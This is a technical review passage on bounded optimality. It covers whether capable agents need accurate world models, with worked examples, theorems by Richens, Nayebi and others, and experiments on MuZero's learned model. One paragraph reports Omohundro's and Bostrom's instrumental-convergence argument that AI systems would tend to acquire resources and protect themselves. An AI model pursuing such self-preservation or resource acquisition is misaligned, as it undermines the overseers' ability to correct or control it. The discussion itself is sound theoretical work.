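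All of these results assume that the agent treats the recalled number as accurate. Gossner and Steiner also study an agent that corrects for its limited memory. It can remember only whether a probability was "high" or "low", and it uses Bayes' rule to work out what that memory implies when it makes a choice. Its beliefs are right on average, although it may remember "high" much more often than "low". Its choices are still worse on average than they would be with full memory, but it doesn't need a bias in its average belief.

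A program can also store the true number and correct it afterwards. If the ticket buyer stores 0.5 and subtracts 0.1 each time it recalls the number, it makes the same choices as if it had stored 0.4. The two programs differ only in where they make the correction, and they score equally under Definition 6 if the subtraction takes no extra time.

### Planning over a shortened future

In a Markov decision process, the discount factor γ determines how far ahead it is worth planning, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Designers often give the planner a lower discount factor than the true one, which saves computation. If the model is accurate and the planner exact, this cannot improve the plan. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that the shorter horizon can lead to a better plan when the program has estimated its model from limited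 data.

Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. The left door gives an immediate reward of 1, and the right door gives none. Each door leads with probability 1/2 to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and otherwise to an empty room, so going left is better by 1. The agent knows the rewards but uses ten past observations of each door to estimate where it leads.

With the true discount factor of 0.99, the paying room is worth 99. If the right door has led there at least one more time than the left door, the right door looks better by at least 8.9. This happens 41% of the time, and the agent goes the wrong way. A planner with a discount factor of 0.4 values the paying room at only 0.67, which can never outweigh the immediate payment, so it always goes left. Even after 10,000 observations of each door, the planner with the true discount factor still makes the wrong choice about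 8% of the time.

The short-sighted planner is right here only because both doors lead to the same places with the same probabilities. If the right door led to the paying room 90% of the time and the left door only 10%, the short-sighted planner would still go left and lose about 78.

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit as protection against overfitting, or mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. They fix the rewards and count the policies that are optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. With γ = 0 and no ties, only one policy qualifies, the one that always takes the highest immediate reward. The number never falls as γ rises. With 10 states and 2 actions, it reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, as long as the highest available reward is not the same in every state. Accidents in the data can therefore lead a planner with a long horizon to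 many more wrong policies.

They also prove an upper limit on what the planner loses. If the agent has observed each action n times in each state and all rewards lie between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is no more than

R × (γ_true − γ) / ((1 − γ_true)(1 − γ)) + 2R / (1 − γ)² × √(log(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / (2n))

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the cost of ignoring the distant future, and it falls to zero as γ approaches its true value. The second term is the cost of errors in the model. It grows with γ but shrinks as n increases, so more data generally favours a longer horizon.

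Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with 10 states, 2 actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. For each world, they created 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, ranging from 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions. On average, the best discount factor for planning was between about 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. This corresponds to a planning horizon of only two or three steps, compared with about 100 for the true discount factor.

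Planning with the lower discount factor is mathematically the same as planning with the true one, 0.99, and wrongly believing that the world may end after each step, with no further rewards. For a planning discount factor of 0.4, the believed chance of ending is 1 − 0.4/0.99, or about 60% per step, and for 0.65 it is about 34%.

But a proof in the same paper shows that the planner also acts as if it held a quite different false belief, that nothing changes on most steps. For discount factors of 0.4 and 0.65, it would have to believe that its action leaves the state unchanged 98–99% of the time, in addition to whenever the original model predicts no change. We can't tell from the planner's choices which of these beliefs it has, if either. Its code may contain only a model estimated from the data and a small discount factor.

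The random worlds probably exaggerate the benefit of a short horizon. In each one, any action can lead to half of all the states, so an agent's current choice soon has little influence on where it ends up. In a world with long corridors and distant rewards, a planner that looked only three steps ahead might never find the rewards.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar effect when the program lacked computation rather than data, with an accurate model but too little time to search it. They used UCT, an algorithm that simulates many possible futures from the current state, on a standard planning problem called RockSample. The program always earned the most with an intermediate search depth, although complete runs lasted hundreds of steps. The best depth increased as they raised the number of simulations from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. Deeper searches spread a fixed number of simulations over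 many more possible futures, so each estimate is less reliable.

### What a larger machine changes

More computing power reduces the advantage of a distorted model, though not always steadily. A faster machine can simulate the two gambles more times before it has to choose between them.

| Simulations | Rejects bad gamble, true frequencies | Rejects bad gamble, optimal rule | Average earnings, true frequencies | Average earnings, optimal rule |
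|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 83% | −0.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | 0.86 | 2.36 |
| 1,000 | 97% | about 100% | 2.15 | 2.42 |

The optimal rule outperforms the undistorted sampler by more with 100 simulations than with 10, because it benefits from the extra simulations before the undistorted sampler has enough to sample the loss reliably. By 1,000 simulations, most of this advantage is gone.

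The program's beliefs about frequency also become more accurate, because their bias is roughly inversely proportional to the number of simulations. With 100 simulations, the average estimate for the loss is 1.02%, close to the true 1%. But a program that follows the sampling rule still simulates the loss half the time, however many simulations it runs, which is another reason to treat the rule as a way of searching and not as a false belief.

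In the ticket example, the best bias is half the size of the recall error. If the error falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the best value to store rises from 0.4 to 0.45, and the benefit of the bias falls from 0.005 to about 0.001 per ticket. More generally, Gossner and Steiner show that the best bias never exceeds the largest possible recall error, so it approaches zero as that error does.

Netzer, Robson and colleagues (2024) describe an exception in *Risk Perception*. Their agent estimates a lottery's value by combining noisy signals about it. If it combines them too coarsely, its attitudes to risk remain distorted even as the noise disappears. In an earlier draft, Netzer and colleagues trace a similar result to agents that underestimate the complexity of their decision problem. For an agent that understands the problem, the distortion disappears with the noise. More precise memory is therefore not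 enough to remove the distortion if the procedure that uses it is itself flawed.

In planning, a faster machine helps directly if the program was short of simulations, but it doesn't supply missing data. The best discount factor in the random worlds would approach 0.99 only with far more data than the agent had. Extra computing power could still help a program that is short of data, by letting it average over all the models that fit its data instead of planning with a single estimate. If its prior probabilities were right and it could carry out the whole calculation, it would get the highest possible expected reward and gain nothing from planning with a shortened future.

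The other distortions also lose their advantage once a program can compute the best policy from the true model in time. However, a bigger machine doesn't make harmless errors matter, so a program still gains nothing by predicting the colour of an irrelevant lamp.

### Ignoring a constant factor in speed

Exact bounded optimality is sensitive to hardware, because a slightly faster machine may have a different best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant factors, as computer scientists do when comparing algorithms. A sorting method whose running time grows like n log n counts as better than one whose time grows like n², even if a programmer could double the speed of either.

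Let n measure the complexity of an environment, and let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest score that program l gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n. Program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some fixed number k for which

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n), for every rival program l′ and every n above some threshold

Here kM is the same machine made k times faster, or given k times as much memory. The program only has to match its rivals when its machine is k times better than theirs, and k must stay the same however complex the environments become. Another version uses average scores instead of the worst case. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program k times as long, because these programs control how long they deliberate.

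The three decision procedures from the deadline example show how much the extra speed can help. Russell and Subramanian build a "universal" program for unknown deadlines. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best ones for 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. With these procedures, it does nothing at first, then runs r1 twice and then r3. On the original machine, r3 finishes only after 11 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time up to 10 seconds, the universal program scores 0.16, while the best program scores 0.25.

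On a machine four times as fast, the universal program has r1's answer after half a second and r3's after 2.75 seconds. At every moment, its answer is at least as good as the best program's answer on the slower machine, and its score is 0.55. In this case, a machine four times faster makes up for the designer not knowing when deadlines are likely to fall. An accurate belief about deadlines is therefore useful for exact bounded optimality but unnecessary for asymptotic bounded optimality.

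At the opposite extreme, a program that models far more than it needs can also satisfy the definition. For the door and the 100-colour lamp, a machine 10,000 times faster makes up for the time spent working through the full transition table. But if a room of complexity n contains n two-colour lamps, the full table has 4^n times as many entries as the table for the door. No fixed k is then enough, and with a fixed deadline the planner that uses the full table is not asymptotically bounded-optimal. The result depends on how the computation needed for accuracy grows with n. An equally accurate model that stored each lamp separately would need far less computation than the table.

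The sampling methods differ in the same way when disasters are rare. In the bad gamble, a program that simulates outcomes at their true frequencies needs 176 simulations to reject the gamble as often as the optimal rule does with ten. A machine about 18 times faster would be enough for that one gamble. But if more complex environments contain ever rarer and worse disasters, no fixed speed-up is enough for all of them. The program has to oversample extreme outcomes or take them into account in some other way. Even a program with perfectly accurate probabilities can fail to do this, because the requirement is about how it uses its model.

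Russell and Subramanian speculate that asymptotically optimal designs will stay the same over a fairly wide range of machines. They expect this to fail for very small machines, where a slight change in speed or memory can change the best design, and for machines powerful enough to compute the classically optimal decision. Even if they are right, a design that stays optimal across machines need not contain an accurate model, because optimality is defined only by comparing scores.

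*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a stricter comparison that doesn't ignore constant factors. It measures a system's performance at every amount of computational work, while holding fixed how much outside information the system receives. One system dominates another if it needs no more work to reach any level of performance the other can reach. Often neither system dominates. For example, one chess engine may play better when it has little time to compute, while another may gain more from extra time. The same can be true of a crude model and an accurate one, and the better choice then depends on how much work the program can do before it has to act.

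## Does success across many tasks require an accurate model?

A program can ignore anything its tasks don't depend on, so a program with many tasks can ignore less than a program with one. The colour of a lamp is irrelevant to a robot that only has to open a door, but it matters if the robot may later have to find the red lamps.

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would develop some of the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, protecting themselves and making decisions rationally. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed this idea under the name "instrumental convergence" and included better reasoning among the aims that most agents would share. Whether an agent wants to cure a disease or win at chess, it will usually choose better actions if it predicts their consequences correctly.

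For an ideal agent this is close to a theorem. Free information can't lower its expected utility as long as nobody else reacts to what it knows, because the agent can always ignore the information. On a real machine, though, information takes up memory and time. Bostrom himself allowed for exceptions. An agent with inconsistent probabilities might accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, but it has little reason to remove every inconsistency if nobody ever offers it such bets.

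The argument is about many agents, each with its own goal. It implies that each agent gains from being accurate about something, but that something may differ from agent to agent. Suppose a building has 1,000 doors, and each of 1,000 robots has to get through a different one. Each robot gains only from a good estimate of how easily its own door opens. A single robot that might have to use any of the doors needs estimates for all of them.

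The claim that a single agent needs an accurate model to succeed at many tasks is therefore much stronger. It is also the claim relevant to bounded optimality, because a single task distribution can contain many goals. For programs that plan with an explicit model, the claim is already supported by the fact that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as tasks are added. Richens and colleagues prove a version that applies to agents with any internal structure.

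### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. The transition probabilities never change, the agent has at least two actions, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each requiring the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be several sequences joined by "or", in which case the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

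The agent's failure rate on a goal is the proportion by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and the agent succeeds 72% of the time, its failure rate is 10%. The theorem assumes that this rate is at most δ on every goal up to depth n.

Suppose a push opens a certain door 90% of the time, and a robot can always shut the door and try again. The robot's goal is to push the door ten times and correctly predict, before it starts, whether the door will open more than k times. It steps right to predict that it will, or left to predict that it won't. Nothing the robot does after this step can change how many pushes succeed, so for a given k, the best choice depends only on the probability that a push opens the door.

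| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better choice | Choice of a robot that believes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | More than 7 | More than 7 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | More than 8 | At most 8 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most 9 | At most 9 |

As k rises, an optimal robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 9, because nine out of ten matches the true probability of 0.9. A robot that believes the probability is 80% switches at 8. With k at 8, it succeeds 26% of the time when it could have succeeded 74% of the time, a failure rate of 64% relative to the optimal robot. Varying k tests the forecast at different thresholds, as varying the price of umbrellas does in John Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem.

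An agent with a failure rate above zero may sometimes choose the worse option, but only if its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the better one. The agent therefore can't switch very far from the average number of openings. If N is the number of pushes and P the true probability, a standard inequality limits the distance to √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)). Dividing this by N gives the error in the estimated probability. Each push takes two subgoals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result, and the first step takes another, so N pushes make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. Theorem 1 follows:

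error in the estimate of P ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.11 at depth 51. Depth can also make up for a high failure rate. If an agent achieved only a tenth of the best possible success rate on every goal up to depth 5,001, its choices would still determine P to within about 0.03. The proof needs only about n either-or goals for each transition, so the agent doesn't have to perform well on every goal.

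Rare events are harder to estimate accurately. For P = 0.001, the bound at depth 51 is 0.007, seven times the true value. Suppose a door jams once in 1,000 pushes. A robot that believes it never jams will always bet on as few jams as possible. On goals like the ones above, this is the best choice until the goal requires 693 pushes, when at least one jam becomes more likely than none. The error therefore doesn't show on shorter goals. If jams do serious harm, the designer's utility function may penalise the error heavily, but Theorem 1 covers only whether the agent reaches its goals.

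### Short-sighted agents

Theorem 2 shows that agents with one-step goals don't need an accurate model. Suppose a robot has to open one of two doors with its next push. If the doors open 90% and 60% of the time, a robot that believes the chances are 20% and 10% still picks the right one. It only needs to know which action is more likely to work.

Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal at every one-step goal, we can't use its choices to narrow down any single transition probability. Any choices would be optimal if all actions had the same effects, and the probability could then be anything from 0 to 1.

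However, the result depends on goals being all-or-nothing. A one-step task with varying stakes, like buying an umbrella at a changing price, can still require accurate probabilities.

### An experiment with 20 states

To test their method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. Each agent learned a model of the environment from that experience and used the model to plan. The researchers then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone, using simpler either-or goals than the ones in the proof. The table gives some of the average errors.

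| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Increasing the depth beyond 50 made little difference, probably because most of the remaining error was in the agents' own models. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 100% and Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered fairly accurate models from the agents with the most experience, because their average failure rate was low.

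The experiment shows that the recovery method works even when the theorem's assumption is badly violated. It doesn't test whether a successful agent needs a model, because all of these agents had one by design.

### Weaker assumptions

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a similar result for agents with a low average failure rate, including agents that choose at random between actions. In an either-or goal like the ones above, suppose the better option succeeds with probability 1/2 + g and the other with probability 1/2 − g. If the agent picks the worse option with probability w, then

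failure rate = w × 4g / (1 + 2g)

For the ten pushes with k = 8, g is 0.24 and the failure rate is 0.64w. The agent can pick the worse option at most about 16% of the time if it is to keep the failure rate below 10%. But if the chances are 52% and 48%, an agent that always picks the worse option has a failure rate of only 8%. To succeed, the agent therefore needs to tell probabilities apart only when the difference between them noticeably affects its bets.

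The weaker assumption leads to a weaker guarantee, because only part of Nayebi's bound on the average error shrinks as the number of attempts grows. The rest is proportional to the average failure rate. This makes sense because an agent with an average failure rate of 5% might know nothing about one transition in 20 and everything about the rest. Longer goals wouldn't provide any information about the transitions it doesn't know.

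Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, keeps the worst-case assumption but also allows random choices, provided the failure rate is below 1/2. The proof fails at 1/2 because an agent could toss a coin between the two options every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. These goals combine only two sequences, while the earlier ones combine a sequence for every possible order of successes and failures. For example, the robot might have to choose between opening the door r times in a row and failing to open it once. If the door opens 90% of the time, a single failure has a probability of 10%, 21 successes in a row have a probability of 10.9%, and 22 have a probability of 9.8%, so an optimal robot switches to the single failure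 at r = 22. A robot that believes the door opens 80% of the time switches at r = 8.

The same paper extends the result to agents that can't see the state of the environment. Even an agent that sees nothing must know the transition probabilities to be optimal at these goals. Because there is no time limit, it can act at random after its first step until it has happened to make all the required attempts, but it can choose the right first step only if it knows these probabilities. Cifuentes points out that the result may fail if delay is penalized. It does fail if the goals concern the agent's observations instead of the underlying states, because a blind agent can then be optimal without knowing anything about the world. Nayebi has a version for goals about observations, in which the agent's memory must distinguish two histories if they call for clearly different bets about what it will see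 next.

### Models of some of the world

These results still assume that the agent is competent, on average or in the worst case, at goals that cover the whole environment. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, limit the goals to actions that the agent can reliably carry out. For example, a robot arm can pick up a block that has nothing on top of it, but not one across the room. If the agent is good at long sequences of feasible actions, its policy contains an accurate model of those actions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee an accurate model of the others.

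A partial model can also make planning much faster. If a task requires one particular sequence of five actions, with 20 possible actions at each step, a random search takes 20^5, or 3.2 million, attempts on average. If the partial model includes only four actions, the search takes 1,024. But if the model leaves out an action that the task requires, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore also describe a search that occasionally tries the omitted actions.

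One experiment tested partial models on a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together, with a language model predicting the result of each action. With three blocks, a planner that considered every action found no reward within its limit of four simulated searches and never completed the task. When a language model first listed the feasible actions, the planner needed 2.75 searches on average to find a reward and completed the task in five steps. With five and seven blocks, it also earned more reward than the planner that considered every action. Each comparison used only four runs. The benefit came from considering fewer actions, so the results are evidence that omitting actions from a model can help, but not that inaccurate predictions can.

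Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue against assuming that an agent is competent across an entire environment. They consider agents that are not fully optimal and whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. Such an agent's failure rate must get arbitrarily close to 100% on some sufficiently deep goals. For instance, small losses can compound. If an agent is 1% less likely than the best policy to complete each stage of a goal, its chance of completing 69 stages is half the best possible. So for these agents, increasing the depth can't make up for a high failure rate indefinitely, because the failure rate eventually rises too.

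Their own theorem works one transition at a time. If an agent has a failure rate of at most δ, with δ below 1/2, on a set of goals that test a particular transition, then its behaviour determines that transition's probability with an error of at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

however badly it does elsewhere. In one of their comparisons at n = 100, this bound is 0.7 percentage points and the one from Theorem 1 is 5.3.

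Checking whether an agent has mastered a transition requires the true probability or a good estimate of it, for example from a simulator. Without either, an observer can mistake a bad agent for a competent one. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can always construct a false model in which the same behaviour looks competent. They make no claim about the agent's beliefs regarding transitions it hasn't mastered, because it may have failed through bad planning rather than a false model.

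They also tested an agent in a maze with 625 cells. The agent consistently found a nearly optimal route when they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it.

### When the environment changes

So far the environment has stayed the same and only the goals have varied. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies the opposite case, where an agent has one utility function but must cope with changes to its environment.

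Suppose an agent checks a barometer each morning. The barometer is low on 30% of days, and it rains on 80% of those days and 5% of the others. As before, the agent loses 1 unit of utility by taking an umbrella and 10 by getting wet, so the umbrella is worth taking if the chance of rain is above 10%. To choose well, the agent needs to know only that rain is more likely when the barometer is low.

Suppose someone jams the barometer at "high" and tells the agent. The reading no longer gives any information about the weather, so the chance of rain is the average over all days, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 27.5%, and the agent should take an umbrella. An agent that thought barometers controlled the weather would expect rain only 5% of the time and leave the umbrella at home, with an expected loss of 2.75 instead of 1. Both agents' theories fit all the data from before the change, but adapting to it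 correctly requires knowing what causes what.

A second change reveals the probability of rain. Suppose the barometer is jammed and a machine prevents rain with probability q, which the agent knows. The chance of rain is then 0.275 × (1 − q), so a well-informed agent takes an umbrella if q is below about 0.64. An observer who knows the costs and sees where the agent switches can work out the 27.5% chance of rain without the machine.

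Richens and Everitt generalise this to many variables. They allow changes such as fixing a variable at some value, shifting it or flipping it, and doing any of these with some probability. For almost all decision problems of the kind they study, an agent's optimal choices under every such change determine all the causal relations and probabilities among the variables that can affect its utility. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be undetectable. The theorem doesn't require the agent to model variables that can't affect its utility.

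The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a new ward, where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To do well there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect each other.

The theorem assumes that the agent copes with a very large set of changes, that the changes can alter which decision is best, and that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables its utility depends on. The last assumption excludes most planning problems. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan have extended the result to sequential decisions in which the agent's actions do affect those variables. The 2026 paper considers agents that must work out from experience what kind of environment they are in, so any world model has to be in their memory.

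Coping with new environments requires more knowledge than coping with new goals. As Richens and colleagues point out, an agent can achieve every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. For example, an agent that never has to deal with a jammed barometer can succeed while wrongly believing that the barometer's reading causes the weather.

Even an agent with all the correct transition probabilities can be wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose pushing and pulling each open a door half the time. In one building, a hidden latch makes both work or neither. In another, exactly one of the two works on each attempt. If the latch resets at random after every attempt, the two buildings have the same transition probabilities. A robot that mistook one building for the other would be wrong about whether pulling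 would have worked when a push failed, but it could still be optimal at every goal. Nayebi proves that transition probabilities usually don't determine what would have happened under a different action.

### What if the world is too big?

Many researchers doubt that any agent could be competent at every goal in a realistic environment. In 2024, Javed and Sutton set out the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is much larger than any agent in it. If so, an agent can't learn one complete solution and keep it, so it should keep updating an approximate one as its circumstances change.

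Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, give a reason to think that more powerful hardware won't change this. They treat the agent as part of its environment. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, simple rules update an infinite grid of black and white cells, and a suitable pattern of cells can carry out any computation. An agent in such a world would be a finite pattern of cells, so it would always have less capacity than its environment. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent faces the equivalent of a partly hidden environment with infinitely many states.

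An agent with a narrow task may not need to model most of the world. A thermostat, for example, can control a room's temperature without a model of other planets. The big world hypothesis rules out a complete model of the world, but whether the agent loses anything by not having one depends on its task distribution. If its tasks change over time, the best program may keep an accurate model only of the agent's current surroundings and overwrite that model when the agent moves on.

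### Would a bounded-optimal program meet the conditions?

According to all these theorems, an agent with a low enough failure rate on certain goals must have an accurate model. But a bounded-optimal program may not have a low failure rate, because the rate compares an agent with the best possible policy, however much computation that policy requires. For example, even the best chess program for an ordinary computer may score much lower than perfect play would.

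The worst-case assumption fits bounded optimality especially poorly. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 doors account for 95% of a robot's tasks, all equally important, and the robot can store only 100 probabilities. The best program may well store the probabilities for those 100 doors. It could then fail almost completely at some goals involving the other 900, in which case Theorem 1 guarantees nothing about any part of its model. Lu and colleagues' result, which covers each transition separately, could still apply to the 100 doors the robot has mastered. Nayebi's result is also closer to Definition 6, because it uses average performance and V is an average over tasks. But the goals in Nayebi's average test every transition equally, while the robot's actual tasks might never test most transitions.

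The theorems also imply that a machine needs a certain amount of memory to be good at many goals. An environment with 10 states and 2 actions has about 2^330 possible transition tables if every transition probability is a multiple of 0.1. If an agent's failure rate is at most 10% on all goals up to depth 251, then by Theorem 1 its behavior determines each probability to within less than 0.05, which is enough to identify the whole table. The agent must therefore behave differently for each table, and for most tables its program and memory must together hold about 330 bits. An optimal policy for one fixed set of rewards takes only 10 bits. For most of these tables, even the best program on a machine with room for 100 bits can't keep its failure rate within 10% on all the goals.

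Most of the goals in these proofs have no deadline. When a goal does have one, a program may also fail often because it runs out of time, even if its model is perfect. An observer who tried to recover the model from the program's choices could then seriously underestimate what the program knows.

### Must the program use the model?

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent plans with it. For the door that opens 90% of the time, a robot's program could just list eleven answers, one for each k from 0 to 10: "more than" for the first nine and "at most" for the last two. An observer can infer the probability from this list, but the program doesn't have to use it as a prediction.

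The probabilities stored in the program can also be wrong if the rest of the program corrects for the errors. An observer who sees only the program's choices will still recover the true probability, so the theorems don't rule out false explicit models.

The method can detect a false model if the observer instead assumes that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, whether or not they work in the real world. The same procedure then recovers those beliefs. For example, a robot that switches at k = 8 when it should switch at 9 must believe that the door opens about 80% of the time. But this assumes that the agent has a model and plans well with it.

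Limited memory makes long lists of answers less plausible. An environment with 10 states and 2 actions has 200 transition probabilities, and testing each one with 125 attempts takes 126 either-or goals, so a full list would need 25,200 answers. A program could save most of this space by storing only the value of k at which each set of answers switches. But that value divided by the number of attempts is roughly the transition probability. Storing something very close to an accurate model is therefore a good way for a small machine to handle all these goals, even if its designer never meant it to have one.

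## What kinds of models do trained AI systems learn?

Training an AI system is a search for a good program. The system is usually a neural network, which turns inputs into outputs using millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Its designers fix the network's size, and a training algorithm gradually changes the numbers to improve the network's score. Like Definition 6, this search compares programs of limited capacity by their results, so trained networks are a natural place to look for the kinds of models the theory allows.

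Trained networks are only indirect evidence about bounded-optimal programs. Training can settle on a program far from the best one the network could run, and none of the experiments below rules this out. The training score can also differ from the utility function the designers care about. An error in a trained network's world model could therefore be one that never lowered the training score, or one that did but that training failed to remove. To tell these apart, we need to know where the errors are and what makes them go away.

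### A model of rewards and values

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind that is built from three networks. The first turns recent observations, such as images of a video-game screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and predicts its value and how likely MuZero is to choose each action. Before each move, MuZero uses these networks to simulate many possible futures, and it favours the action it explored most.

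Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the networks by running the model for five steps along the actions MuZero had actually taken and correcting errors in the predicted rewards, values and choices. The training never compared a predicted hidden state with what the game showed next, so the hidden state doesn't have to match the true state of the game, or even contain enough information to redraw the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that are best for planning.

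MuZero plans with an explicit model, but the model's states need not correspond to anything in the game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this approach a "task-relevant misspecification", which keeps the model accurate about values even where it is wrong about observations.

MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, although it had to learn the rules that AlphaZero was given. Its median score across 57 Atari video games was 2,041%, where 100% is the score of human testers. In Go, planning with the learned model worked as well as AlphaZero's planning with a perfect one, even when both had up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as MuZero had in training. Planning helped much less in Atari, where the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may be less accurate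 in Atari.

Grimm and colleagues connect this training method to proper value equivalence, which requires a model to give the right value to every policy in a chosen set. They prove, under a smoothness assumption, that a simplified version of MuZero's training error puts an upper limit on the model's error in valuing one policy, the one MuZero is currently following. But their guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for all deterministic policies, which is much more than MuZero's training requires of the model.

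To narrow this gap, they stored some of MuZero's past policies and trained the model to get the values of those right too. In a test on the 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames of play, this raised the median score by a small but significant amount. Unless the extra training helped in some other way, some of the errors that the original training allowed must have been lowering MuZero's scores.

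### When MuZero considers unfamiliar actions

If training covers only the current policy, the model should be least reliable about actions this policy rarely takes. He, Moerland and colleagues tested this in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), using Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task; Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft; and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 agents in each of the first two and 20 in Breakout. For each agent, they compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the sequence actually earned.

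The model's predictions for the agent's own policy were almost perfect one or two steps ahead but got worse over longer sequences. The model was therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that had produced its training data. Jinke He and colleagues then ranked all possible sequences of four or eight actions by how likely the agent was to take them, and found that the model's error was larger for less likely sequences.

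In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were very inaccurate about the better policies that the same agents followed later. These errors limit how much an agent can improve by planning, because a planner can't choose a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

Jinke He and colleagues tested planning with MuZero's learned model by replacing the value network with random play simulated in the model, so that the search depended more on the model's predictions. They also removed the policy prior, which normally guides the search by predicting which actions MuZero will choose. Without the prior, planning worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior restored, planning improved on the prior's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but much less than with a perfect model. In Breakout it didn't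 improve on them at all.

The prior seems to protect MuZero from its model's errors, because it leads the search towards actions that the agent often takes, and the model is most accurate about those. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that the model was more accurate along the futures explored by a guided search than along those explored by an unguided one. MuZero can therefore play well with a model that is wrong about many possible actions, because the rest of the program rarely uses those predictions.

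The errors still lowered the score, because a perfect model led to better play in the same search. The task depended on unfamiliar actions, but the training data contained little information about them.

### What MuZero's hidden states contain

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained five versions of MuZero, one each for Go on a small board, the board game Gomoku, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Each version had an extra network, a decoder, that learned to reconstruct the board or screen from MuZero's hidden state.

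In familiar positions, the decoder drew Go stones accurately. In the Atari games, it got most outlines right but missed some small moving objects, including the ball in Breakout. The pictures got worse as the model predicted further ahead. In the board games, they still followed the true course of play fairly well over long predictions. In Atari, they stayed close for five steps, the length used in training, and then drifted. The pictures were also worse for positions from early in training, which the final agent rarely encountered.

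The decoder's failure to reconstruct the ball doesn't show that the Breakout agent's hidden state lacks information about it. The ball covers very few pixels, so leaving it out increases the decoder's average error only slightly. The agent has to hit the ball to score, and its average of 359 points a game would be hard to explain if it couldn't tell where the ball was.

The decoder may also make MuZero's model look more complete than it normally is, because Guei and colleagues trained it together with the rest of the program, which encouraged the hidden states to contain information about the picture. The decoder had no consistent effect on performance. With it, the program was somewhat better at both board games and Ms. Pacman, and slightly worse at Breakout and Pong. Being able to redraw the screen therefore seems neither necessary for good play nor very harmful to it, at least for networks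 of this size.

Guei and colleagues report that planning can correct for the model's growing inaccuracy, but that very large searches can make MuZero play worse. This resembles the earlier result that a planner with limited data or computation can do better by looking less far ahead.

### Agents that rarely see the world

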